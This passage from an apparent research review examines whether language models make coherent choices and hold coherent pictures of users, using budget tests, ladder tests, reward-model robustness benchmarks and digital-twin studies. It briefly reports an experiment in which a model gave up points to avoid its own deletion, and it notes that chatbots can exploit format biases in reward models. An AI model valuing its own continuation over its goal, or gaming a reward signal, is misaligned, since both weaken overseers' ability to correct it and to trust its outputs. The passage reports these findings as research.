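| People | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5, prices stated the other way round | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, choosing from 11 bundles | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

In the third row, the researchers replaced "1 point = X units" with "Y points = 1 unit". The budgets were the same, but the model's consistency fell sharply, and by more than people's did. The near-perfect scores therefore depended on one way of presenting the problem.

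The utility functions fitted to the choices give another reason for caution. Chen and colleagues used them to estimate how much weight GPT-3.5 put on each good and how readily it traded one for the other. The weight on the first good was between 0.50 and 0.51 in all four settings, while people's ranged from 0.51 to 0.74. The estimate of how readily it traded was also close to 0.5 every time, while people's ranged from 0.33 to 0.98. GPT-3.5 divided points between meat and tomatoes in almost the same way as between itself and a stranger, so it may have applied one rule to the prices, whatever the goods were.

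Telling the model that it was a young child, an elderly person or a college graduate changed neither its scores nor its estimated preferences. Chen and colleagues see this as a reassuring sign that the model treats groups alike. It would be a failure in an assistant meant to represent a particular user, because the model apparently ignored the description. Among the human participants, preferences differed between demographic groups.

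*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) extended the method to moral views. In each of 161 rounds, 39 models chose from 100 combinations of answers to five questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. A constraint linked the answers, so a model often couldn't give its ideal answer to every question at once. Seror compared each model's consistency with that of random choices from the same lists.

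Seven of the 39 models passed at the 5% level. About two would have passed if all had chosen at random, so some of the seven probably do have consistent views. Seror emphasises that every provider had at least one model that passed, but the other 32 models didn't do clearly better than chance. The lists may have made the test harder, since they often left out a model's preferred combination. The seven also had mild views, with ideal answers mostly close to the middle of the scale from 0 to 5, and a model can be consistent simply by always choosing the most neutral combination available.

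These are the models' own choices. Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, comes closer to testing a model's picture of someone else by having o1-mini make budget choices in assigned roles. The model's average CCEI was 0.127 as a biotechnology expert and 0.298 as an economist, compared with 0.916 and 0.850 for two versions without a specialist role. If asking a model to choose as a particular kind of person has this effect, a model that chooses consistently for itself may not do so for a user.

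However, the evidence is weak. The two versions without a specialist role violated GARP in 99 and 70 of 100 sets, so the roles mainly affected the size of the violations. Wen also gives GPT's earlier score as 0.873, which doesn't match the averages that Chen and colleagues reported. A CCEI of 0.127 would require the model to keep rejecting bundles that cost about an eighth of what it spent, in favour of bundles that it rejected elsewhere when they were just as cheap relative to its spending. This is so extreme that the answers may have been recorded or processed incorrectly. The roles also described a professional outlook, such as concern for biosafety, which gives little guidance on how to divide points between products A and B.

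### Costs implied by medical decisions

Choices can reveal trade-offs even without prices. A doctor who is unsure whether a patient is ill has to weigh a false alarm against a missed illness. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, inferred how language models weigh them. For each patient, they asked a model for the probability of illness and, in a separate question, asked it to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. They then estimated the penalties for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral that best explained the model's decisions.

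For example, let a false alarm cost 1, a missed illness 4 and a deferral 0.5. If the probability of illness is 30%, the expected costs are

$$\text{diagnose: } 0.7 \times 1 = 0.7, \qquad \text{rule out: } 0.3 \times 4 = 1.2, \qquad \text{defer: } 0.5$$

so a model with these costs should defer. If the probability is 60%, diagnosing costs only 0.4 and becomes the best choice. Multiplying all three costs by ten changes nothing, so only their ratios have meaning.

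The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the model's stated probability, predicted the model's decision. The data came from four tasks about heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants.

| Model | Costs fitted to its decisions | Costs it reported in general | Costs it reported for specific cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 28.0% |
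| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 60.4% |

The models were therefore partly coherent but mostly poor at describing their own trade-offs. The comparison favours the fitted penalties because the researchers chose them to match these same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time on some tasks. Any set of penalties that gives deferring a low enough penalty will predict such decisions, so a high percentage of correct predictions on those tasks is weak evidence of how a model weighs the two kinds of error.

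When the decision prompt repeated the model's own probability estimate, the model deferred less often, as though its cost of deferring had risen. Fitted costs now predicted between 85% and 100% of its decisions. Repeating the estimate should not have changed the decisions of a model that had stable costs and was already using that estimate.

In the test closest to serving a user, the researchers told the models which costs to apply. The costs implied by the models' decisions usually moved towards the stated ones, but often fell short or overshot. They moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 25% with minimal reasoning, and more often still for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to end up close to the target. After these instructions, fitted costs still explained 74% to 77% of each model's decisions. A patient who told the model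 how much she feared a missed illness could therefore get fairly consistent decisions that did not match her priorities.

### Choosing from budgets for a described person

*Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (Kim, Kovach and colleagues, 2024) had already used budgets to test a model's picture of a particular person. The 2026 version tests GPT-5, Gemini and Claude. Each model saw up to 125 investment choices by a simulated customer, then recommended how that customer should divide 25 new budgets between two risky assets. One number in the customer's utility function set general risk aversion, and another set the extra weight given to the worse outcome.

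For a typical customer, GPT-5's recommendations were within 5% of the ideal ones on average after only five observed choices. But 120 more choices barely improved them for most customers. GPT-5 learned about strong risk aversion but mostly failed to learn the weight on bad outcomes. Claude learned both the risk aversion and the weight for a wide range of customers. Three standard machine-learning methods also improved consistently with the same data, so the choices contained the information that GPT-5 missed.

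Kim and colleagues measured how close the recommendations came to the customer's best choices, not whether they satisfied GARP. A tester could add that check and apply it to travellers as follows:

1. Simulate travellers with known utility functions for two goods, such as museum visits and boat trips, and include some with opposite tastes. Describe each one to the model in words or through past choices. These travellers' own choices satisfy GARP, so a perfect picture of any of them would score 1.
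2. Draw about 25 pairs of prices at random, and calculate how often random choosers would violate GARP on exactly those budgets.
3. Present each budget in a separate conversation with the same description, and ask which affordable bundle would suit this traveller best.
4. Repeat the questions with the prices stated the other way round. Calculate the CCEI for each traveller from both versions together, since they concern the same person.
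5. Combine the choices made for two travellers with opposite tastes and calculate the CCEI again. It should fall. If it stays near 1, the model has probably treated them as the same person.
6. Offer each traveller two bundles and a third, then replace only the third. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) uses this design for LLM judges, keeping the first two options in the same order and counting how often the preference between them reverses.

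The wording of the third step matters when the model is unsure about the traveller. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that she has the boat lover's utility function and a 40% chance that she has the museum lover's. It can recommend the bundle with the highest value of

$$V(x) = 0.6\,U_{\text{boat}}(x) + 0.4\,U_{\text{museum}}(x)$$

V is itself a utility function, so these recommendations satisfy GARP, and the tester won't mistake uncertainty for incoherence. Asking the model to predict her average purchase wouldn't have this advantage, because averages of consistent choices can violate GARP.

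The tester also knows which bundle each traveller would have chosen, and can use the same answers to score the model's accuracy.

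## Which changes to the options should alter a judgment

Adding a third flight to a menu shouldn't reverse a choice between the first two, but changing one of those two flights sometimes should. Suppose a traveller who wants to keep costs down is choosing between an eight-hour flight at $300 and a five-hour flight at $400. If the airline cuts the five-hour flight's fare to $340, an assistant should predict that she is more likely to take it. If the airline only changes the listed duration from five hours to 300 minutes, the prediction should stay the same.

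*Monotonicity* requires that improving an option, from the target's point of view, never makes the model less likely to choose it for her. *Invariance* requires that a change the target doesn't care about leaves the judgment alone. Let p(a, m) be the probability that the model gives to option a on menu m. If m⁺ is the same menu with a improved, and m′ is the same menu with an irrelevant change, then

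$$p(a, m^+) \ge p(a, m), \qquad p(a, m') = p(a, m)$$

The table gives three assistants' probabilities that she takes the five-hour flight.

| Assistant | Original offer | Fare cut to $340 | Duration given in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reacts | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Reacts to everything | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Reacts to the fare only | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

An assistant whose judgments never change passes every test of invariance. It also satisfies the monotonicity formula, which requires only that an improvement not lower the probability, so staying at 0.30 is enough. A tester must therefore also require that a large enough improvement raise the probability. An assistant that reacts to every change passes the fare cut test, and its fault shows only when the units change.

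### Seven versions of one outcome

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested monotonicity in models' own choices, in response to the finding that larger models' choices fit a single utility function more closely. They argue that fitting a function to a fixed set of choices is easy, and that coherent values should also extend to new versions of the same options.

Claude Opus 4.6 turned statements from that earlier work into *ladders*, each with seven versions of one outcome from worst to best and the original in the middle. The steps had to change the quality of one thing, for example from a poor generator to an excellent one, and not the number of generators. GPT-5.5 checked the ladders, and 100 of 146 passed.

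Each tested model then chose between every step and each of 30 fixed comparison statements. It answered every pair 20 times, ten in each presentation order, which came to about 420,000 answers per model. A ladder's seven win rates against one comparison statement form a curve, and the curve passes if it never falls:

$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \dots \le p_7$$

The table covers the six models tested both with and without reasoning. It shows the share of each model's 3,000 curves that passed and the share with a statistically reliable upward trend.

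| Model | Never fall, no reasoning | Never fall, reasoning | Upward trend, no reasoning | Upward trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

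Across all 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves never fell. But when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. A model may therefore prefer step 5 to step 4 and still choose step 5 over some third statement less often than it chooses step 4 over that statement, which violates strong stochastic transitivity.

Coherence didn't rise steadily with size. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 with or without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0% without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues caution that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Reasoning helped more than size within the GPT-5.4 family, where Nano with reasoning beat the full model without it. But reasoning lowered GLM's score by almost nine points.

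The measure is arguably too strict about small dips. A curve that climbs from 0.10 to 0.90 fails if it slips from 0.50 to 0.48 on the way, even though chance alone can cause such a slip. If a model's true win rates rose evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 and the tester estimated each from 20 independent answers, the estimates would show at least one dip more than 70% of the time.

Ajayi and colleagues made the measure strict because, if a model preserved the order, a better step would never win less often against the same statement. They accept that the models respond to the ladders. The closest curve that only rises or only falls accounts for 93% of the variation in a typical curve, and for 95% of ladders, knowing the step helped predict choices that the researchers had held back. They also report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1, which leaves less room for chance than in the calculation above.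 This is good evidence that the models contradict themselves, but the 93% fit suggests that many of the contradictions are small. For a travel assistant, a dip matters most when it changes which flight the assistant recommends.

A more serious weakness of the measure is that a flat curve passes. Opus has the highest score in the table, but its average win rates hardly changed from one step to the next. That may be reasonable, since an improvement in someone's finances, however large, might not outweigh a comparison statement about saving lives. It could also mean that the model barely took the steps into account. In all six models, reasoning reduced the share of curves with an upward trend, so part of its apparent benefit may come from flatter curves.

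The ladders themselves may explain some dips. When the researchers checked whether each step changed only the intended property, 9 of the 146 ladders clearly passed, 22 clearly failed, and 115 were inconclusive. They kept the inconclusive ladders that passed the remaining checks. The evidence for differences between topics is also weak. Without reasoning, 68% of curves about life and species never fell, compared with 38% for personal freedom, but these figures come from only four and three ladders, respectively. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text.

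### When a flat response counts as a failure

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, treated flat responses in the opposite way. They had eight models play a game in which they picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In five versions, picking 3 also brought a consequence for the model, such as deletion or reduced computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. In the sixth, picking 2 brought free time. Each model played 50 times at every level.

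To count as coherent, a model's choices had to depend reliably on the level, differ at least moderately between low and high levels, and change in one direction, either gradually or in a single jump. Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence met these criteria. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the three points when the severity of deletion was 4 or lower and never took them when it was 5 or higher.

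Another 26 combinations counted as having no trade-off. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, responded in the same way at every level of every consequence. But the prompt set maximising points as the goal. A model that always picks 3 may be following that instruction, or it may give the consequences no weight, and either would be consistent. Sonnet 4.5's response to restrictions on its capabilities ran from one extreme to the other, yet it counted as weak because it didn't move steadily in one direction. So 5 in 48 is the share of cases with a clear and orderly trade-off, and the share with coherent preferences could be much higher.

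Neither experiment can show whether a model overlooked a change or noticed it and didn't care, because nobody knows what these models ought to care about. A tester can avoid this problem by describing a traveller to an assistant and saying what the traveller cares about.

### Purpose, wording and chance

Invariance tests need a way to compare the effect of harmless changes with the effect of meaningful ones. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, divide the variance of a model's answers into three parts: what the user wants to know, how she words it, and the model's own instability when it answers an identical question again. If v is the answer, u the user's purpose and w the wording, then

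$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[v \mid u]\big)}_{\text{purpose}} + \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(E[v \mid u, w] \mid u)\big]}_{\text{wording}} + \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(v \mid u, w)\big]}_{\text{instability}}$$

For example, a tester asks an assistant for the most that a bargain hunter and a hurried traveller would each pay for a flight, and words the question in two ways. The answers average $340 and $360 for the bargain hunter, and $460 and $480 for the hurried traveller. The travellers' averages, $350 and $470, each lie $60 from the overall average, so purpose contributes 60² = 3,600 to the variance. Each wording's average lies $10 from its traveller's average, so wording contributes 10² = 100. If repeated answers to an identical question have a standard deviation of $20, instability contributes 20² = 400. The shares are then 88% for purpose, 2% for wording and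 10% for instability.

Kunievsky and Evans applied this to factual estimates, not preferences. For each of 15 questions, they varied a key quantity across three values, such as income in a question about tax. They produced 50 wordings by machine-translating the question through other languages and back into English, and collected 50 answers to each version. The five models they tested were small or are now old, but the results illustrate how the parts can differ.

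| Question (what varied) | Model | Purpose | Wording | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax owed (income) | Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Trucks for a move (number of boxes) | Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 2.3% | 17.3% |
| Trucks for a move (number of boxes) | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4% | 4.8% | 92.8% |
| Travel time to Sydney (city of departure) | Gemma 3 27B | 1.1% | 37.9% | 61.0% |

Wording accounts for less than 5% of the variation in the 8B model's answers to the question about trucks, but this doesn't show that the model is robust, because the number of boxes accounts for even less. Kunievsky and Evans therefore also report the variation due to purpose (here, the number of boxes) as a share of the variation due to purpose and wording combined. On this question, that share is 33% for the 8B model and 97% for the 70B model.

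These shares depend on the cases a tester picks. Comparing a student with a millionaire would raise the share for purpose even if the model had not improved, and a low share for Sydney is not a flaw in the model if the cities are about equally far away. Like the distance score for state distinction, the shares don't measure direction, so a tester has to check monotonicity separately.

An assistant's recommendation is often a choice with no numerical value. For such cases, Kunievsky and Evans replace variance with entropy, which measures how unpredictable the choice c is:

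$$H(c) = I(u; c) + I(w; c \mid u) + H(c \mid u, w)$$

The three terms have the same roles as before. The first, for instance, measures how much more predictable the recommendation becomes when the user's purpose is known.

### Reward models and harmless edits

Invariance matters especially for reward models. If a reward model gives higher scores to answers in a certain format, a chatbot trained on those scores can learn to use that format instead of giving better answers.

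*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of edit to pairs of responses from a standard benchmark and checked whether ten leading reward models of the time still preferred the better response. Some edits were paraphrases or typing errors. Others were more adversarial, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of the better program and "good" to every line of the worse one. Many edits applied equally to both responses. For example, putting quotation marks around an answer might justify a lower score, but putting them around both shouldn't change which is better.

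Accuracy fell for all kinds of models, and some edits reduced it to below chance. In the benchmark's mathematics problems, the correct solution always had its final answer in a box and the incorrect one always had it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy dropped from over 95% to 73%, so it had evidently relied partly on the format. Among the seven models that output a score directly, the one most accurate on the original benchmark lost its lead under 18 of the 28 edits.

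A reward model can also become much less certain without changing its preference. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the probability that the model gives to the better response before and after an edit. It tests whether the average fall is larger than chance would explain and whether it exceeds a limit the tester sets. A fall from 0.95 to 0.60 would leave accuracy unchanged but still count against the model.

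Training can reduce the problem. Wu and colleagues penalised a reward model for giving different scores to a response and its paraphrase. On ordinary chat, the edits then lowered its accuracy by 7.9 percentage points instead of 15.3, although its accuracy on the unedited pairs fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. Such a penalty rewards only invariance, so a model could minimise it by giving every response the same score. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained for both invariance and sensitivity to changes that matter. Some of their added pairs differed in a quality that matters, such as factual accuracy, and were labelled with the better response as the winner. Others paired two responses with an unrelated question and were labelled as ties. This raised average accuracy on the same benchmark by up to 5.4%.

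*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) comes closest to testing a model's picture of a user. Zhou and Li wrote four responses in clearly different styles to each of 1,097 requests, then wrote four requests that were more specific, each suited to one of the responses. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery suited a terse, formal response, and a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop suited a casual one. Each specific request came in three wordings.

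A reward model that ignored the user and ranked the four responses the same way every time would be perfectly stable across wordings. But each response is the right choice for exactly one of the four requests, so this model would choose correctly 25% of the time and get 50% of the pairs right. The best scores among 24 reward models were 49% for choosing the right response and 70% for pairs. The best models therefore respond to what users ask for, but they still pick the wrong style about half the time. Reward models that output a score tended to balance accuracy and stability better than language models acting as judges.

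### Who decides whether a change matters

The rules of Othello determine which differences between two games matter, but which differences between two options matter depends on the person choosing. *DynaCF* (2026), another method for making reward models more robust, treats verbosity, formatting and tone as surface features, and counts it against a reward model if changing them shifts the model's preference. Zhou and Li treat conciseness and formality as things a user may want. Each approach is right for some users. Ajayi and colleagues had to leave out jobs, books and the growth of particular religions, because no direction of change would be better for everyone.

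*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) counts an edit as harmless only if people would still rank the two responses in the same order. That is the right condition, but a tester can't confirm it by checking that the meaning is unchanged. The tester has to ask people how they rank the edited responses, or ask the traveller if the test is about one traveller's preferences.

Alternatively, the prompt can state the user's preference. The same edit can then test monotonicity for one user and invariance for another, as the next table shows for edits to one of two flights.

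| Edit | She wants low fares and doesn't mind when she leaves | She wants to leave early and doesn't mind the fare |
|---|---|---|
| Fare falls by $60 | More likely to choose it | No change |
| Departure moves from 10 a.m. to 7 a.m. | No change | More likely to choose it |
| Duration given in minutes | No change | No change |

An assistant fails this test if it never reacts to changes to the options, reacts to every change, or assumes that everyone wants the cheapest flight. The simulated users in Qiu and colleagues' flight experiment suit the test well, because if a user gives a feature zero weight, changing that feature shouldn't alter the judgment.

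A prompt about choosing a flight has to say what the traveler doesn't care about, since someone who never mentions departure times may still have strong views on them. It should also describe the flights fully, or the assistant may reasonably take a very low fare as a sign that luggage costs extra. Some preferences are strongest for a value in the middle of a range. If the traveler likes to leave at about nine, a series of options ordered from worst to best should run from times far from nine to times close to it, rather than from early to late.

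Rewording also needs care, because the way a traveller writes can be evidence about her age or background, and so about what she wants. An assistant isn't necessarily wrong to respond to that evidence, but Kunievsky and Evans point out that a model sensitive to phrasing may serve people worse because of their dialect or education. A tester can avoid the ambiguity by rewording only the question about the traveller and leaving her own words unchanged.

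## Accurate pictures of inconsistent people

Most of the tests so far assume that the traveller's own choices would pass them, but a real traveller's might not. She may like a flight more when the airline gives its duration as five hours than when it gives it as 300 minutes. An assistant that predicted this difference would fail the invariance test because its picture of her was accurate.

As an argument, the difficulty looks like this:

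1. People sometimes make choices that no utility function fits.
2. An accurate picture of a person predicts the choices she really makes.
3. An accurate picture of such a person therefore predicts choices that no utility function fits.
4. A coherent picture predicts only choices that fit a utility function.
5. So no picture of such a person can be both accurate and coherent.

Psychologists still dispute how often step 1 holds, but step 4 is false because it confuses the coherence of the picture with the coherence of the preferences it describes. An assistant's judgments about the traveller can be consistent with one another while predicting that she will contradict herself.

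### Predicting that someone will cycle

Suppose that, over many trips, a traveller takes flight A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 80% of the time. No mixture of consistent rankings could produce these figures, because matching the first two would require putting A above C at least 60% of the time, and she takes A over C only 20% of the time. Three assistants predict each choice and estimate the probability that her choices would form a cycle if she made each of the three choices once.

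| | A over B | B over C | C over A | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller herself | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Assistant that expects the cycle | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Assistant that denies the cycle | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Assistant that tidies her choices | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The figure of 0.52 is 0.8³ + 0.2³, which assumes her three choices are independent. Even if they aren't, the chance that at least one goes the less common way is at most 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the chance of a cycle is at least 0.4.

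The assistant that expects the cycle has an accurate, coherent picture of someone with incoherent preferences. The assistant that denies the cycle predicts each single choice equally well, but its answer of 0.05 contradicts its other three answers. A tester can see this without knowing anything about the traveller. The assistant that tidies her choices would pass any test of transitivity but is badly wrong about A and C.

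Some of the earlier tests therefore work for any traveller. A tester can always reword the question about her, shuffle dated evidence, or check that the assistant's probabilities fit together. Transitivity, GARP, menu independence and invariance to redescribed options are different. Failing one of them counts against a prediction only if the traveller herself would have passed. (It can also count against a recommendation, if the tester asked what would suit her best.)

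A developer can excuse a model's contradictions as faithful copies of a person's only if the two match in where they occur, which way they go and how often they occur. Checking that takes data on people, which the dollar audit of six models didn't include.

### How often people contradict themselves

The best-known evidence that people's preferences can cycle comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), he offered students pairs of gambles from a set of five. Gamble *a* had a 7 in 24 chance of paying $5.00. Each later gamble had a slightly better chance of paying slightly less, down to gamble *e*, with an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. He showed the odds as a shaded part of a disc, without numbers. He expected people to overlook the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and pick the larger prize, but to notice the large difference between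 *a* and *e*.

He tried this on 18 students, picked the eight who seemed to fit the pattern, and had them make each choice 20 times over five weeks. One student chose *a* over *b* 75% of the time, *b* over *c* 85%, *c* over *d* 80% and *d* over *e* 85%, but chose *a* over *e* only 15% of the time. Six of the eight students had at least one cycle in their majority choices. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students afterwards, they were almost certain that their own preferences satisfied it.

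Tversky chose the gambles and the students to produce cycles, so his experiment doesn't show how common cycles are. It may not show that anyone's preferences cycled at all. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe a dissertation adviser who meets her student at whichever of three places is closest to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her ranking of the places is consistent each day, but her majority choices across the three days form a cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test whether any mixture of rankings could have produced a person's choices, the same condition discussed earlier for language models.

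Tversky's student violated the condition, but by an amount that chance could easily explain. The student chose *a* over *c* 70% of the time and *c* over *e* 60% of the time, so under a mixture of rankings, the student would have to choose *a* over *e* at least 30% of the time. The observed rate was 15%, but with 20 choices per pair, the standard error of that 15-point gap is about 17 percentage points.

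Regenwetter and colleagues then applied the test to 107 sets of choices from earlier studies, many of them designed to produce cycles. Only four violated the condition significantly at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about five such results in 107 tests. This is good evidence against many people sharing the same cycles, but weaker evidence about individuals, because these data sets pooled many people's choices and averaging can hide cycles that differ from person to person.

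Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, compared this approach, which assumes that people draw a ranking at random for each choice, with an alternative. *Risky Decision Making* (2016) describes Birnbaum's version as a mixture of true preferences disturbed by errors, and reports that recent studies failed to replicate Tversky's pattern. But *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (Ranyard, Montgomery and Konstantinidis, 2020) reviewed six replications and found that many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways. Part of the disagreement is about which standard to apply, since the adviser violates weak stochastic transitivity too. On this evidence, clear cycles in one person's preferences are uncommon. If an assistant predicts a cycle it hasn't seen in the traveller's choices, the prediction is more likely to come from a fault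 in the assistant than from the traveller's preferences.

Contradictions between pricing and choosing are easier to find. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971 that many people choose a bet with a high chance of a modest prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second bet. Researchers call this a *preference reversal*. A common explanation is that people setting a price start from the size of the prize.

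The traveller in the opening example may do the same with flights. If so, an assistant could correctly predict both that she would name a price that favours the five-hour flight and that she would book the eight-hour one. To check whether the assistant expects this mismatch, a tester can ask it a third question, whether she would turn down the flight that her own prices favour. If it says no, it contradicts its first two predictions, and its picture of her is incoherent.

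### Twins that are more consistent than people

Models more often err by making people too consistent. An early report, *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Ryan Liu and colleagues, 2024), compared the leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with a large record of people's actual decisions. Whether the models were simulating people or predicting their choices, their answers followed expected value (the average payoff of each option) more closely than people's choices did. People also tend to assume that others act rationally, and the models' inferences from other people's choices closely matched those of human observers, so the models had apparently learned how people expect each other to behave.

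Digital twins built since then err in the same direction, even though they are built from hundreds of a person's own answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies on people and their twins. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of 164 measures.

One of these studies asked 400 people about hotel, ticket and other fees. People picked the right definition of a fee 51.75% of the time and their twins 99.88%. On a seven-point scale, people rated the fairness of the fees at 3.28 on average and twins at 3.27, but the twins' ratings had half the spread. The twins' opinions also varied more with politics than people's did. For each step towards the conservative end of a five-point scale, support for regulating prices fell by about 0.44 points among people and about 0.97 among twins. Another study measured 200 people's taste for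 minimalism and then asked them to choose between rooms and wardrobes. Taste predicted the choice of wardrobe with a correlation of 0.44 for people and 0.65 for twins. The correlation was higher for twins in all four choices, but the overall difference was not statistically significant.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured the same tendency across a whole survey. They gave two models the profiles of 14,000 real respondents from 28 European countries and compared answers to 15 attitude questions.

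| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation due to the profile, as a share of the variance in people's answers | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Effective number of independent dimensions | 9.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Correlation with the typical answer for the profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the matched person's answer | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |

The second row measures how weakly a respondent's answers are related to each other. It would be 15 if every answer were unrelated to the others, and 1 if a single trait determined them all. Careless or accidental answers raise the figure for people and make their answers harder to predict from a profile. However, the models' answers remained more predictable even when Suchecki and Florès assumed that half the variance in people's answers was noise. Asking the model again didn't restore the missing variety, since its repeated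 answers varied only 12% as much as the part of people's answers that the profile didn't explain.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites the political scientist Philip Converse, who argued in 1964 that ideology ties together the views of politically engaged people far more than those of the wider public. A model that infers a person's opinion on taxes from her opinion on immigration will therefore often portray her as more consistent than she is.

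Twins also come too close to textbook rationality. In *Twin-2K-500*, people repeatedly guessed which of two outcomes would come next when one was more likely. The best strategy is always to guess the likelier outcome, which about 30% of people did and every twin did. Another experiment used the Allais problem, in which two versions of a choice between gambles should get the same answer from anyone who satisfies independence. People's answers differed between versions, while every twin took the safer gamble in both. (Each person saw only one version, so this result shows inconsistency in a population, and not necessarily in any one person.)

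Newer models vary widely on the same experiments. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested six models on 16 human effects. Gemma 4 31B reproduced 5 of them, and DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11.

But twins can also reproduce a bias that the people they represent don't show. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, people were more likely to take a green energy plan when it was the default, but showed no such effect when given a famous organ donation experiment. Their twins showed the default effect for organ donation but not for green energy. When donation was the default, 88% of twins and 61% of people ended up as donors. The twins had probably learned the published result of the famous experiment, so their inconsistency came from the literature and not from the people themselves. In a new shopping task, a group of 501 people showed the attraction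 effect, but the twins didn't. That result is less clear, because the twins chose the target product so often overall that adding a decoy could hardly increase its share.

For many of these people, an orderly and rational twin would be evidence of an inaccurate picture, but a developer who saw only that the twins were orderly and rational might take this as evidence of accuracy.

### Comparing a model with a person's own repeat answers

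If people don't always give the same answer twice, 100% accuracy is the wrong target. *Twin-2K-500* therefore asked participants the same questions again a few weeks later. The two sets of answers had 81.72% agreement on the study's accuracy measure, which gives partial credit for near misses. The twins' score of about 88%, mentioned earlier, is their accuracy of 71.72% divided by 81.72%.

That score makes the twins look more accurate than they are, because random answers, which reached 59.17%, would score 72% on the same scale. If random answers count as 0 and a person's own repeat answers as 100, the twins score about 56. High baselines also inflate scores in other twin studies. According to *Synthetic Personalities*, twins built from two-hour interviews scored 0.83 relative to people's own consistency on a general social survey, but personas built from demographics alone scored 0.74.

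Retest agreement isn't a strict upper limit either. Suppose a traveller takes flight A over B 70% of the time, independently on each occasion. Her choices on two occasions agree with probability

$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

but an assistant that always predicts A is right 70% of the time. It would score 121% of her own consistency without any error in the calculation. Repeat answers are more useful for finding out how much of a person's behaviour is stable enough to predict.

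*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, August 2026) divided each answer into the average person's answer and the individual's deviation from it. In the *Twin-2K-500* data, 61.2% of the variance in these deviations was stable from one occasion to the next. The digital twins' predictions accounted for 5.3% of the variance, or about 9% of the stable part, so most of what they missed was lasting information about the person.

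General habits of giving high or low answers made up only 6.4 of the stable part's 61.2 percentage points. The other 54.8 were specific to particular questions, as when someone likes window seats more than most people do but cares less about legroom. The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

Richer descriptions of people helped only modestly. In the data from the 19 studies, GPT-4.1's predictions accounted for 0.1% of the variance in deviations with no personal information, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model's predictions. Training a model further on human answers raised the spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the added variation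 didn't match the real differences between people, and the model recovered less than half as much of the question-specific part as before.

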